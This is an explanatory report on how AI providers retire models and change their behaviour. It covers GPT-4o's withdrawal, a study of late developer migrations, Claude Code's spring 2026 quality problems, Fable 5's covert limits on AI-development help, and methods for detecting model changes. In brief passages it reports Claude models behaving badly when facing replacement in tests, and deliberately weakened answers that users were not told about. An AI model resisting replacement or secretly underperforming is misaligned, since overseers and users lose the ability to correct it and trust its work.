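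Only releasing GPT-4o's weights would permanently prevent OpenAI from withdrawing the model. A February 2026 petition for their release had 472 signatures by October, while an older petition asking OpenAI to keep GPT-4o available had 23,930. In July a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights group asked OpenAI to release the March 2025 version under Apache 2.0, a licence that allows almost any use. In October a campaigner called BlueBeba proposed that OpenAI release the finished model without its training data or methods. BlueBeba also complained that OpenAI considers GPT-4o too valuable to give away even though itَ considers the model too outdated to offer.

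OpenAI can hold both views without contradiction. It says that ChatGPT's voice mode and image generation use a base model similar to GPT-4o's, so releasing the weights could show competitors how its current products work. Release is also irreversible. OpenAI could withdraw the flattering April 2025 update within days because every copy was on its own servers, but it couldn't have recalled downloaded copies or rerouted a suicidal user's messages away from them. The coalition points out that OpenAI had rated GPT-4o low-risk for cyberattacks, biological threats and autonomous action, but those ratings don't cover emotional dependence, the harm at issue in the lawsuits.

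The coalition also asked OpenAI to at least promise not to delete the weights. OpenAI had not responded by October 2026. Anthropic made such a promise in November 2025 for all its publicly released models, for as long as the company exists. Storing the weights is cheap compared with running the model and would keep the other options open, but it would not by itself let users talk to the model.

The most serious objection to all of these remedies except longer notice is that they could prolong a harmful attachment. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* reports one critic's argument that GPT-4o mirrored people's emotions and reinforced their delusions. The critic saw the campaign to save the model as evidence of the problem, because GPT-4o had become so good at pleasing people that they fought to protect it.

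The worry about delusions is reasonable, but the campaign to bring GPT-4o back is weak evidence of them. People also protest when a company discontinues a harmless product they love, and some of the protesters mainly wanted their writing tool back. If critics treat every objection to a model's removal as a symptom, no user can give a legitimate reason for keeping it. Stephanie Johnson, a psychologist interviewed by Quiroz-Gutierrez, thought that some socially isolated or neurodivergent people could benefit from practising social skills with a friendly chatbot. She also warned that those who relied on it most might grieve as they would for a friend. A sudden removal is therefore hardest on the people the critics most want to protect.

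Keeping GPT-4o while sending dangerous conversations to a better model is a sensible compromise in principle, and the crisis scores in Keeman and Keeman's study support it. But OpenAI rerouted too many conversations and hid the switches from users. It could have rerouted only conversations that showed signs of acute distress, and labelled each switched reply. A teenager describing self-harm would still have reached the safer model, while an adult complaining about their boss could have stayed with GPT-4o. OpenAI could also have set an end date when it brought the model back in August 2025. Subscribers would then have had six months to finish their projects and get used to the idea of losing it, without OpenAI having to run GPT-4o any longer than it did.

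## Model retirements and the applications they broke

When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, users could continue their old conversations with a newer model. Retirement from an API is usually more abrupt, because requests that name the retired model fail. Anthropic's API, for example, returns a 404 ("not found") error. A support chatbot or invoice sorter built on the retired model stops working until somebody changes the software.

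Providers announce retirements weeks or months ahead and recommend a replacement. Even so, many developers switch only after the old model has gone.

### What the providers promise

OpenAI promises six months' notice for most models in its API, while Anthropic's *Model deprecations* sets a minimum of 60 days. Google publishes the earliest date it might shut a model down, according to Kim's *When the Model Retires* (2026).

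| Type of model | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generally available | At least 6 months | At least 60 days | Not before a published date |
| Specialised variants and image models | At least 3 months | At least 60 days | Not before a published date |
| Previews | As little as 2 weeks | At least 60 days if publicly released | At least 2 weeks |

The translation agency from earlier needs one employee for seven and a half weeks to adapt its prompts to a new model. With sixty days' notice (about eight and a half weeks), that employee would have to start within a week of Anthropic's announcement. Anthropic partly makes up for the short notice by publishing the earliest date it expects to retire each model, usually a year after release. A firm that adopted Claude Fable 5 on its release in June 2026 can plan on keeping it until June 2027, although Anthropic calls these dates tentative.

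In 2025, Anthropic announced the retirement of four older models about six months ahead, but it has given 60 to 62 days' notice for every retirement announced since December 2025.

OpenAI has given less notice than its policy requires. On 14 October 2026 it announced that the remaining versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would shut down on 14 January 2027, three months later. The policy allows a faster timetable for safety or compliance reasons, but OpenAI gave neither reason in its schedule. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum contains a complaint that the shutdown came "without required notice".

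In early 2026, Google gave users of Gemini 3 Pro Preview 11 days' notice. In June it gave 15 days' notice for three Veo video models, none of which had "preview" in its name. On 8 October, Google deprecated Gemini 3.7 Flash, 56 days after releasing it, and began sending requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash. It did the same with Gemini 3.5 Flash, whose requests now go to 3.6.

Redirecting requests to a new model keeps software running, but the customer may never have tested that model. For sorting invoices, the new model is probably better than an error. A clinic that has checked one model's summaries of medical notes might prefer an error, because its staff would notice it.

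Announcements also don't reach everyone who needs them. Anthropic emails customers who use a model through its own API, but tells those on cloud platforms to check the dates themselves. Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for the Claude models they operate. Some people depend on a model through another company, such as the automation platform Make, which warned its customers in *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* that workflows using Claude Sonnet 4 or Opus 4 would fail. Kim found developers who had learned of a retirement from a 404 error, and notes that a provider's email may go to a contractor who once created the account's key.

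### Why providers don't keep every model running

Anthropic says it retires models to free capacity for new ones. Its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) explains that the cost and complexity of keeping models publicly available grow roughly in line with the number of models the company serves.

A server can answer quickly only if it already has the model's weights in memory, and it can't use that memory for another model at the same time. Suppose a large model needs eight chips that cost $2 an hour each. Keeping one copy ready for a year costs about $140,000, no matter how many questions it answers.

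A commenter in *Anthropic commits to model weight preservation*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, doubted this explanation. The commenter argued that most of the cost presumably comes from answering millions of users, so running an old model once a month should be cheap, and asked how OpenAI managed to keep about 100 models in its API.

An occasional session would suit a researcher repeating an experiment, but a customer's chatbot has to respond within seconds at any hour. OpenAI's long list is a better objection, because it shows that a large provider can keep many models running if it wants to. OpenAI also says some developers may be able to buy dedicated capacity after a model's shutdown, so for a big enough customer the obstacle is the price.

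To save capacity, Google has limited the Gemini 2.5 models since September 2026 to customers who were already using them. This stops new projects from becoming dependent on an old model and leaves existing ones working.

Anthropic's promise to preserve its models' weights also covers models it makes significant use of internally. Anthropic hopes to offer old models to the public again someday. For now, software that requests a retired model gets the same 404 error whether Anthropic has stored the weights or deleted them. The promise also wouldn't help customers if Anthropic went out of business.

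Anthropic made the commitment partly for reasons unrelated to customers' software. In fictional test scenarios, some Claude models had behaved badly when they faced replacement and had no acceptable way to object. Anthropic also thinks retirement may affect a model's welfare, though this is speculative. It therefore interviews models before retiring them and records their preferences, but it doesn't promise to act on those preferences.

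Claude Opus 3 is the exception to the loss of access. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, developers can still apply to use it through the API, and Anthropic intends to approve requests liberally. The company has not committed to doing the same for any other model.

### How Kim measured the response

Kim studied retirements by searching GitHub, where programmers store code and record each change as a "commit" with a short message. Kim looked for messages that combined the name of a retired model or service with words such as "migrate", "deprecated" or "model_not_found", an error code. The search covered 2024 to September 2026 and returned 22,555 commits from 17,703 projects. Kim could match 5,139 of them to official retirements by OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Of these, 3,933 concerned models that had already shut down, so Kim could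 compare the date of each change with the date of the shutdown.

Two graduate researchers independently read 300 of the matched commits and judged only 62% to be real migrations away from a retired model. The rest included updates to lists of models and unrelated changes that mentioned a model. These false matches were more common before shutdown dates than after them, which made developers look better prepared than they were. In the uncorrected data, 72% of the changes came after the shutdown. Kim used the researchers' labels to correct for false matches and estimated the share at 82%, with a 95% confidence interval of 79% to 84%.

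The median change came 39 days after the shutdown. Only 9% of the late changes came within a week and 55% within three months. Popular projects did no better than obscure ones.

But a late change doesn't always mean an application had broken. The two researchers classed 40% of the genuine late migrations as repairs to a product in use. Another 45% were planned changes that mentioned no breakage, and 14% were tidying up. Multiplying 82% by 40% suggests that roughly a third of all migrations were late repairs. Kim's abstract overstates this by describing the whole 82% as coming after the application had started failing. Some programmers may have stopped using the model months earlier and deleted its name later, and some applications weren't running at all.

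The search could also have missed many developers who prepared in time. Someone who regularly moves to the newest model might write "use Sonnet 5" without mentioning the old one, whereas someone repairing a failure is likely to paste in the error message, which Kim searched for. That would make the late share too high, but Kim also could not count abandoned projects that never switched, which would make it too low. All the projects were public, and companies with private code and paid support staff may respond differently.

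### Does longer notice help?

Kim estimates that 89% of migrations from Anthropic's models were late, compared with 66% for OpenAI and 64% for Google. OpenAI's Assistants API, a service for building chat assistants, had the lowest share of late migrations for any single retirement, at about 13%. OpenAI announced the closure a year in advance and shut the service down on 26 August 2026, according to its *Changelog*.

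The table below groups the OpenAI and Anthropic retirements that Kim lists individually. The shares are not corrected for false matches.

| Notice | Retirements | Changes made after shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 114 days | Six from Anthropic | 79% to 98% |
| 179 to 234 days | Five from OpenAI | 59% to 97% |
| 365 days | OpenAI's Assistants API | About 13% |

Retirements with longer notice tended to have a smaller share of late changes, but most of the evidence comes from the Assistants API. Across 13 retirements, Kim found a rank correlation of −0.53 between notice and the late share, where −1 would mean that longer notice always went with a smaller late share. If there were no real link, a correlation at least this strong would occur by chance about 6% of the time (p = 0.06). For the 12 retirements in the table, the correlation is about −0.46, or about −0.30 without the Assistants API.

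Kim also used a logistic regression on the individual commits to estimate how the odds of a late change vary with notice. Multiplying the notice by about 2.7 reduced those odds by roughly three quarters. On that estimate, if 89% of developers switch late with 60 days' notice, about 64% would do so with 180 days. This result (p < 0.001) looks far more certain than the correlation, but thousands of commits share the same few notice periods, so they are not independent tests of whether notice matters.

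The Assistants API is also unusual because developers had to rewrite parts of their software to leave it, which may have encouraged them to plan ahead. Kim also stopped collecting data about a month after the API closed. Across all the retirements, only 27% of late changes arrived within a month. If the same is true of the Assistants API, its late share will eventually rise from 13% to about 36%.

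Even 36% would be far below Anthropic's 89%, so a year's notice probably helps. The evidence that six months' notice helps more than two months' is weaker. OpenAI gave 183 days' notice for one of its GPT-4 previews, and 97% of the changes still came after the shutdown.

A vague deadline may have little effect, judging by Kim's data on Gemini 2.0 Flash. Google published an earliest shutdown date at release and, according to Kim, later postponed the final date from 31 March to 1 June 2026. Developers moved away from the model at a steady 23 to 29 commits a week from February to July, with no rush before or after the deadline. By contrast, in the week after three of Anthropic's shutdowns, the number of changes rose to 25 times its earlier level. Kim couldn't tell whether Google had switched the model off gradually or the projects depended on it less.

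### What broke, and how much work it took to fix

The two researchers found breakage in 63% of the genuine late migrations from Anthropic's models, 29% of those from Google's and 19% of those from OpenAI's. They also found mentions of breakage in 42% of the early migrations from Anthropic's models, so the shutdowns did not cause all of it.

Usually the feature stopped with an error. One developer's program could still find people to contact but could no longer draft messages to them. In 14 of the 180 genuine migrations, or 8%, the failure was silent. Programmers often write code that catches errors to keep an application from crashing, and this code can hide the problem after a model is retired. An application for identifying breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time. In another project, the AI analysis failed unnoticed for weeks after Gemini 2.0 Flash was shut down.

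Changing the model's name doesn't always fix the problem. Many programs set a "temperature", which controls how random a model's choice of words is. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra doesn't accept custom temperatures, and it can use tools only through a newer interface. Anthropic removed the temperature setting from its API in the version dated 21 October 2026, so programs that still send the setting to that version get an error.

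Most of the changes were small. The amount of work depended on how the application used the model.

| Type of application | Commits | Median files changed | Median lines added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends prompts only | 3,056 | 2 | 6 |
| Agent that uses tools | 506 | 5 | 63 |
| Searches documents and gives the results to the model | 307 | 7 | 155 |
| Uses a fine-tuned model | 62 | 14 | 693 |

When a provider retires a model, it also retires the versions that customers have fine-tuned, or trained further on their own examples. The figure of 693 lines is less reliable than the others because it comes from only 62 commits, many of which nobody checked by hand. In the hand-checked commits, the medians for the three more complicated types ranged from 224 to 411 lines.

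Counting lines of code also misses much of the work. The translation agency could change a model's name in one line and still need 300 hours to adjust its prompts and check the results. Few of the developers in Kim's study appear to have done such checks, since only 4.5% of the messages mentioned an evaluation or a set of tests for comparing models.

In 94% of the migrations, developers edited the program itself, which Kim takes to mean that they had written the model's name into the code. In 26%, they had to edit at least three files. Keeping the name in one settings file makes a later change easier and less likely to be left incomplete.

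Developers rarely left a provider after it retired a model. In the 2,236 migrations that named a new model, 8% of developers moved to another provider and 16% added a second provider while keeping the first. Developers whose applications had broken were no more likely to leave. Kim argues that providers could therefore offer longer notice without losing many customers. But if customers stay even after their applications break, providers have little commercial reason to lengthen their notice.

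Projects did not prepare earlier after going through a model retirement. Kim found 85 projects that had been through at least two, and 73% of their changes were late the first time, with the same share late afterwards. They did fix later problems faster, with the median falling from 45 to 22 days after shutdown. Because there were so few projects, the true share of late changes could have fallen or risen by as much as 13 percentage points.

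### The shutdown of 23 October 2026

In April 2026 OpenAI emailed developers a long list of models it would shut down in July and October. *Deprecation notice*, a thread on its forum, reproduces the email. The October group included GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, the original GPT-4o and several reasoning models, including o1 and o4-mini. Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026) counted 17 model names. OpenAI said the change would improve reliability and make it simpler to choose a model.

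In the email, OpenAI wrongly included a model for searching text and a GPT-4 preview that had already shut down in March. It also gave the undated name "gpt-4-turbo" without saying what would happen to the dated snapshot behind it. Developers had six months to sort this out, but they had to compare the email with a documentation page that was still changing.

People who had fine-tuned models were especially angry. One wrote that many users had spent a disproportionate amount of time adjusting theirs, and another planned to try Mistral, Chinese or open-source models before fine-tuning with OpenAI again. An open-weight model that a customer has tuned and downloaded doesn't have a retirement date.

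OpenAI is also closing its self-service fine-tuning, and existing customers can't start new training after 6 January 2027. A developer's list in the forum thread, apparently from July, marked four of the surviving models as available for fine-tuning: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their "mini" versions. OpenAI now plans to shut down all four on 14 January. A customer who lost a tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 23 October and retrained on GPT-4.1 could use the replacement for at most 83 days.

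OpenAI withdrew the models on 23 October, according to *Fim de uma era* (Batista, 2026), an article in the Brazilian technology magazine BIT. Batista warned that some automation platforms hide the model's name in a settings field, where customers may not think to look. The article doesn't report how many applications failed. OpenAI's changelog has no entry for the shutdown, and its only entry for that day announces a tool for scheduling AI agents. A month later, no discussion title in the deprecations section of OpenAI's forum mentioned breakage on 23 October.

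The lack of complaints may mean that the six months' notice worked or that few people still used such old models, but it is too early to conclude that little broke. Kim's figures suggest that nearly half of late changes take more than three months, so many developers might not respond until after 23 January 2027, and those whose software hides the error may not know about it yet.

### How much an abstraction layer helps

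An abstraction layer, such as the widely used LiteLLM, is code that sits between an application and the models it uses. The application sends requests in one standard form, and the layer translates them for whichever provider the developer has chosen. Some layers can also try a second model if the first returns an error, which could keep an application running even if its developer missed a model's retirement.

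In Kim's study, only 3% of migrations took place in code that already used such a layer, although the automated method missed many cases and the figure was 7% among hand-checked commits. Another 4% added a layer during the migration, which usually made the change much larger, with a median of 164 added lines.

Projects with a layer were late about as often as the others, at 70% compared with 72%. Some of those late changes may have been harmless, because a developer whose application has automatically switched to a second model has no urgent reason to remove the first one's name. The similar rates therefore don't show that layers fail to prevent outages.

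Kim concludes that an existing layer makes the repair smaller, but the median migration added 20 lines in projects with a layer and 8 in those without. Projects with layers are probably more complicated to begin with, so a fair comparison would use similar applications, which Kim didn't do.

A layer also can't make two models behave alike. With one, the translation agency could redirect its requests in minutes, but prompts written for the old model might produce worse drafts with the new one. The layer would help much more if the agency had already tested a backup model on a few dozen past translations. The layer would also need to report each switch, or the agency's translators might spend weeks correcting worse drafts without knowing why.

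Developers who don't want to maintain a layer can still get early warning. Anthropic lets customers download a record of which models each of their API keys has used. OpenAI's API now lists the shutdown date of any model that has one, so a short program could check for dates every day and alert the team. Such a program could have given developers six months' warning for GPT-4 and o1, but only three for GPT-4.1.

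## Changes in behaviour that users were not told about

When a provider changes how a working model behaves, users still get answers and have to notice the difference themselves, whereas retiring a model usually causes an error in software that depends on it. Anthropic made several such changes in behaviour in the first half of 2026, and they are better documented than most because it explained them afterwards.

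### Claude Code in spring 2026

In March 2026 programmers began complaining that Claude Code had become careless and forgetful. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, traced the complaints to three changes the company had made.

| Change | Dates in 2026 | Who could notice it |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | Users of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 who kept the default |
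| A bug that discarded earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Users of the same models who returned to a session after more than an hour |
| An instruction to be brief | 16 to 20 April | Users of those models and Opus 4.7 |

Reasoning effort controls how long a model thinks before it answers. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the app seemed frozen. Anthropic changed the default to medium, which was faster and made users' allowances last longer, although its own tests had shown slightly worse results at that setting. Anthropic explained the change in a message inside the app, but most users left the setting at medium. The company restored the higher default after users said they would rather wait for better answers.

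The bug came from an attempt to save computing. Claude's earlier reasoning normally stays in the conversation as a record of why it made each edit. Anthropic caches recently processed text so that its servers don't have to process the whole conversation again at every step, but the cached text expires when a user takes a long break. Anthropic therefore decided to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour, so that there would be less text to reprocess. By mistake, the software went on deleting it at every later step, and Claude continued to edit files with less and less record of the reasons for its earlier edits. The deletions also stopped the cache from working properly, which Anthropic thinks is why some people used up their allowances unexpectedly fast.

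Opus 4.7 tended to write at length, so Anthropic added an instruction to keep final answers to 100 words or fewer unless the task needed more. Anthropic found no problem in several weeks of testing, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

These changes overlapped, which made them hard to diagnose. A programmer who kept the default effort and left sessions idle for long periods would have had poor results in March and worse ones in early April. A colleague who had chosen high effort and never left a session idle might have noticed nothing until 16 April. Their reports would have seemed to contradict each other. Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first couldn't tell the complaints from the normal variation in user feedback.

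Anthropic's internal tests missed the problems partly because many employees used a different build of Claude Code from the public one. An unrelated internal experiment made the bug harder to reproduce, and a change in how the tool displayed reasoning hid it in most command-line sessions. The bug also appeared only after a long break, and it got past human and automated reviewers and several kinds of software test. Anthropic needed more than a week to find the cause. When it later gave the faulty code to two of its models, Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6 did not.

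The changes affected Claude Code and two related products, the Agent SDK and Cowork, but not the API. Anthropic has since promised to have more staff use the public build, to run broader tests on every change to Claude Code's hidden instructions, and to introduce risky changes gradually. It also reset all subscribers' usage limits.

### What users' own logs showed

On 2 April Stella Laurenzo, a director at the chipmaker AMD, filed a public complaint about Claude Code based on logs of the team's work, according to *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*. The logs covered 6,852 sessions and 234,760 tool calls (actions such as reading or editing a file). InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports that Claude had previously studied code before changing it, but had started editing straight away. This change is consistent with a model reasoning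 less or losing track of its earlier reasoning.

The logs gave clearer evidence of the change than of its cause. Claude wrote the analysis, which benvanik posted as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, and attributed the change to a February update that hid Claude's reasoning from view. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting as bcherny, replied that the update changed only the display.

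The timing is also puzzling, because the analysis dates the start of the decline to February, before the first change on Anthropic's list. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 that month, so part of the difference may come from the new model. The baseline is weak as well, because Claude had deleted the January logs and only a summary survived.

Users raised two further complaints that Anthropic's explanation doesn't address. Some found that Claude Code handed tasks to Haiku, a cheaper model, more often than they expected, and that only the detailed logs showed this. Another user reported that the instruction to be brief was still there after Anthropic said it had removed it. A programmer watching the screen can correct a poor answer from a weaker model, but in an automated process the mistake may surface only several steps later.

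### Fable 5's hidden limits on AI development

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June with a 319-page system card, a document describing the model's abilities and risks. In one paragraph, the company disclosed that it would limit the model's effectiveness when people used it for frontier AI development, such as building the infrastructure that trains large models. Anthropic has since replaced the wording, but Willison (2026) preserved the original in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*.

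Fable 5 openly passed blocked questions about cybersecurity and biology to another model. It would still answer questions about AI development, but less well and without telling the user. Anthropic said it could do this by rewriting the user's prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity while it worked (using "steering vectors"), or applying a small set of extra weights that changed its behaviour. Early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), though the company tracked the problem and changed the design before launch.

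Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Anthropic would have weakened 30% of its answers to those organisations if they sent 0.1% of all requests, or 1% if they were heavy users who sent 3%.

Anthropic imposed the limits because it worried that Fable 5 would speed up competitors who might build equally dangerous systems without equally good safeguards. Its terms already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but the developers it worried about most were those willing to break the terms. It hid the limits because people can probe a visible safeguard, rewording a request until it gets through. A visible safeguard therefore has to be robust, and a robust one takes time to build. Anthropic said a hidden one could be narrower, affect fewer innocent requests and be ready sooner.

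The argument about probing is sound, but hiding the limits would have harmed anyone flagged by mistake. An engineer who unknowingly gets deliberately weakened code may spend a week looking for the fault, or give up on a design that works, when a visible refusal would have let them try another model within minutes. Researchers outside the 0.03% also couldn't have ruled out that a poor answer was intentional.

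The protest began within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes both regular critics of Anthropic and AI safety experts who usually side with it. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy anti-science. Jeremy Howard, who heads the non-profit Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would increase its own power by still using its best model for the research it was hindering elsewhere.

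By 11 June Anthropic had abandoned its invisible safeguards, calling them "the wrong tradeoff" in a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026). Flagged requests in the app now go to an Opus model, and the user sees a notice. In the API, they fail with a stated reason unless the developer has chosen an automatic fallback. Anthropic kept the restriction itself, which Willison would have preferred it to drop.

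### A bug, a cost decision and a deliberate limitation

A user who gets a worse answer usually can't tell whether the provider made a mistake, saved computing time or weakened the model on purpose, though each calls for a different response.

Claude Code lost its reasoning because of a bug. Users could reasonably ask Anthropic for a quick fix and the return of their wasted allowance, but no company can promise software without bugs. Anthropic lowered the default effort deliberately, accepting slightly worse answers in exchange for speed and less computing. That is a fair trade if users know about it and can reverse it, as they could in this case. The limits on AI development were meant to make answers worse. Customers need to know when such a limit applies so that they can take the work elsewhere.

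Outsiders have trouble sorting real cases into these groups. The reasoning bug was an accident, but it came from a cost-saving measure. Anthropic said the measure was meant to reduce delays, while a commenter quoted by InfoQ suspected that the real aim was to spend less on idle sessions. Both motives are plausible, since reprocessing a long conversation takes time, uses Anthropic's servers and counts against the user's allowance. Cherny gave the example of a 900,000-token conversation, in which one message after a break could use a significant part of the limit.

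A provider's general assurances about quality don't rule out deliberate limits on its models. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's statement that it never lowers quality because of demand, the time of day or server load. In April 2026 the company went further and wrote, "We never intentionally degrade our models." Less than seven weeks later, it released Fable 5 with limits designed to make some answers worse. The April statement may have referred only to saving money, but a customer could easily have taken it as a broader promise.

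### How an outsider can detect a change

Repeating a fixed set of test questions reveals a change only if it is larger than the random variation in the scores. If a model answers 80% of questions correctly on average, its score on a 100-question test will typically vary by about four percentage points either way by chance, so a fall from 80% to 75% is weak evidence of a change. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall from 80% to 77%, at the usual 5% significance level, a tester would need about 2,900 independent questions in each round of testing. Anthropic's first tests missed a drop of similar size.

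Frequent testing also produces false alarms. A test at the 5% significance level gives a false alarm one time in twenty when nothing has changed, so someone who tests every day can expect about 18 a year. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) describes a way to avoid this problem by accumulating evidence over time, using statistics designed for continuous checking.

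Large tests are also expensive. One volunteer project tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because the tests cost $5 a day.

A cheaper approach is to compare how often each answer appears, without checking whether it is right. A tester might ask a model to pick a digit 50 times. If it chose 7 on 30 occasions last month and on 12 this month, chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in a thousand times. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) refines this idea by using prompts for which two answers are almost equally likely, so that even a small change in the model can alter which one it gives more often. The paper lists further training, compression of the weights and new hidden instructions among the possible changes.

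Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, used more detailed data. Some APIs report the probability the model gave to each likely next token. The researchers sent the single letter "x", asked for one token in reply and recorded the logarithms of these probabilities. Even these numbers vary between identical requests, because servers process requests in groups and on different chips. The researchers therefore compared averages:

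S = the average, over all tokens, of |mean log probability before − mean log probability after|

To judge whether S is too large to be due to chance, they mixed the before and after samples, split them at random many times and recalculated S for each split. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give an S at least as large as the real one, the model has probably changed.

In laboratory tests, this method detected a single step of further training. Checking one model every hour for a year would cost about $0.14, compared with $146 and $332 for two alternatives. LoRA, a lighter form of training, was hard to detect with any of the methods. The method also needs probabilities, which were reported by only 23% of the services the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a marketplace for models.

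Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 services from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, of which 34 affected open-weight models and none affected OpenAI's 19 services. Most of the services ran open-weight models, so the raw counts exaggerate the difference. If OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft's Azure offered only closed models in this sample, closed models had about 0.3 suspected changes per service per year, compared with 1.1 for open-weight models.

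No provider confirmed a specific change. Lambda and Nebius refused to give details, though Nebius said it made changes regularly. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply. The method can't distinguish a new model from new software or chips.

A provider could defeat such monitoring by recognising test prompts like the letter "x" and answering them with the original model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) therefore recommends prompts that look like ordinary traffic.

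### How a narrow test misled people in 2023

Showing that a model has changed is easier than showing that it has become worse. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-4. In the first version of the study, GPT-4's accuracy at judging whether each of 500 numbers was prime fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. Many users already suspected that OpenAI was secretly weakening GPT-4 to save money, and they took the result as proof.

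In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that all 500 numbers in the original test were prime, and they also tested 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. The March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite", so neither was really checking. On the original test, a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%, and one that always answered "composite" would have scored zero.

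Chen and colleagues added 500 composite numbers to a later version of their study. The fall in accuracy was smaller but still large, from 84.0% to 51.1%, which is about what guessing would achieve. The March version of the model did better here than in Narayanan and Kapoor's test, probably because many of the new composites, such as those ending in 5, were easy to spot, while Narayanan and Kapoor's had no factors below 30.

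Much of the remaining drop came from a change in style. The prompt included an instruction to think step by step. The March version of GPT-4 followed it and wrote 638 characters on average, while the June version did not and wrote about four. Without that instruction, the March version scored only 59.6%, so leaving out the working was enough to produce about three quarters of the eventual drop.

The study's programming test had a similar flaw. The researchers marked down the June version of GPT-4 because it often added text around its code, which stopped the answer from running as it stood. They did not check whether the code itself was correct.

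Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capability (what it can do) from its behaviour (what it does with a particular prompt). They acknowledge that the distinction does little to help a developer whose application has stopped working. Software written to receive only code will fail if the model adds a friendly introduction, however good the code is. The study was therefore good evidence that an update can break an application. But OpenAI had labelled the two versions with different dates, so the study was weak evidence of secret changes.

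### The same open-weight model from different hosts

Customers who rent an open-weight model can move to another host, but the new host may run it differently. Two studies from 2026 tested how much the service varies under the same model name.

*Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Chinese technology company Tencent, compared one version of DeepSeek V4 Flash on DeepSeek's own service and on six other hosts. The researchers sent each service 12 prompts, 50 times each, for a total of 4,200 requests. The prompts asked the model to choose a digit from a short list, sometimes with given odds. The researchers then compared how often each digit appeared with the probabilities DeepSeek reported.

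They measured the difference using KL divergence, a statistic that is zero when two sets of probabilities match. If DeepSeek's service produced each of two digits half the time and another host produced them 75% and 25% of the time, the divergence would be about 0.13.

| Service | Average divergence | Tasks passed on Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek (official) | −0.001 | 53.9% |
| DeepInfra | 0.119 | 51.7% |
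| DigitalOcean | 0.125 | 37.1% |
| Volcengine Ark | 0.159 | 59.6% |
| Baidu Qianfan | 0.188 | 42.7% |
| StreamLake | 0.295 | 58.4% |
| Aliyun | 0.570 | 50.6% |

(The official figure can be slightly negative because the researchers subtracted the divergence they expected from chance.)

All six outside hosts differed from DeepSeek's service by far more than chance would explain, but a larger difference didn't mean worse results. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions, all seven services scored between 69.7% and 74.7%, a spread that chance could explain. On Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 longer computer tasks, Aliyun differed most from the official service but scored only slightly lower, and two other hosts scored higher than the official service.

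DigitalOcean did worst on Terminal-Bench. It also had the most extreme deviations in a separate test of longer answers. The researchers suggest that occasional large deviations may matter more in long tasks. However, 47 of DigitalOcean's 56 failures on Terminal-Bench were timeouts, so slow servers could explain much of its low score.

The study can't show why the hosts differed. One host might use an older version, different software or weights rounded to save memory. DeepInfra disclosed that it used rounded weights, and it was the closest of the six to the official service. Wu and colleagues took most of these measurements only once, and a host's service may differ from week to week.

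*When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) studies practical differences between hosts, but doesn't test whether they ran identical weights. It uses records from the last quarter of 2025 from AI Ping, a Chinese service that lists 29 hosts and can send a customer's requests to any of them. For popular models, most hosts charged within 5% of the official price, but their speed and reliability varied much more. The share of slow responses ranged from under 0.3% at some hosts to nearly 5% at others.

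Other differences could stop an application from working. Some hosts accepted shorter documents than others for the same model. When a request failed, some reported success and returned an empty answer, which a translation agency's software might save as a finished page. On average, 12.2 of the 18 hosts tested supported a given model through an interface compatible with OpenAI's, but only 3.6 did so through one compatible with Anthropic's, so a customer whose software uses Anthropic's interface has far fewer hosts to choose from.

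Li and colleagues also estimated how much customers could save by choosing hosts carefully. About 1.5 million requests to the model Qwen3-32B cost 4,577 yuan when switched between hosts, 37.8% less than the 7,355 yuan at the official price. They didn't check whether the cheaper answers were equally good. Several of the researchers work for the company behind AI Ping, which has an interest in showing that switching saves money.

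### What snapshots fix and what they leave open

Snapshots are meant to keep a model's weights fixed. Chauvin and colleagues monitored a dated GPT-4o snapshot on OpenAI's own service from June to December 2025 and detected no change, which suggests that OpenAI does keep its snapshots fixed. Over the same months, they detected a change in GPT-4o on Azure.

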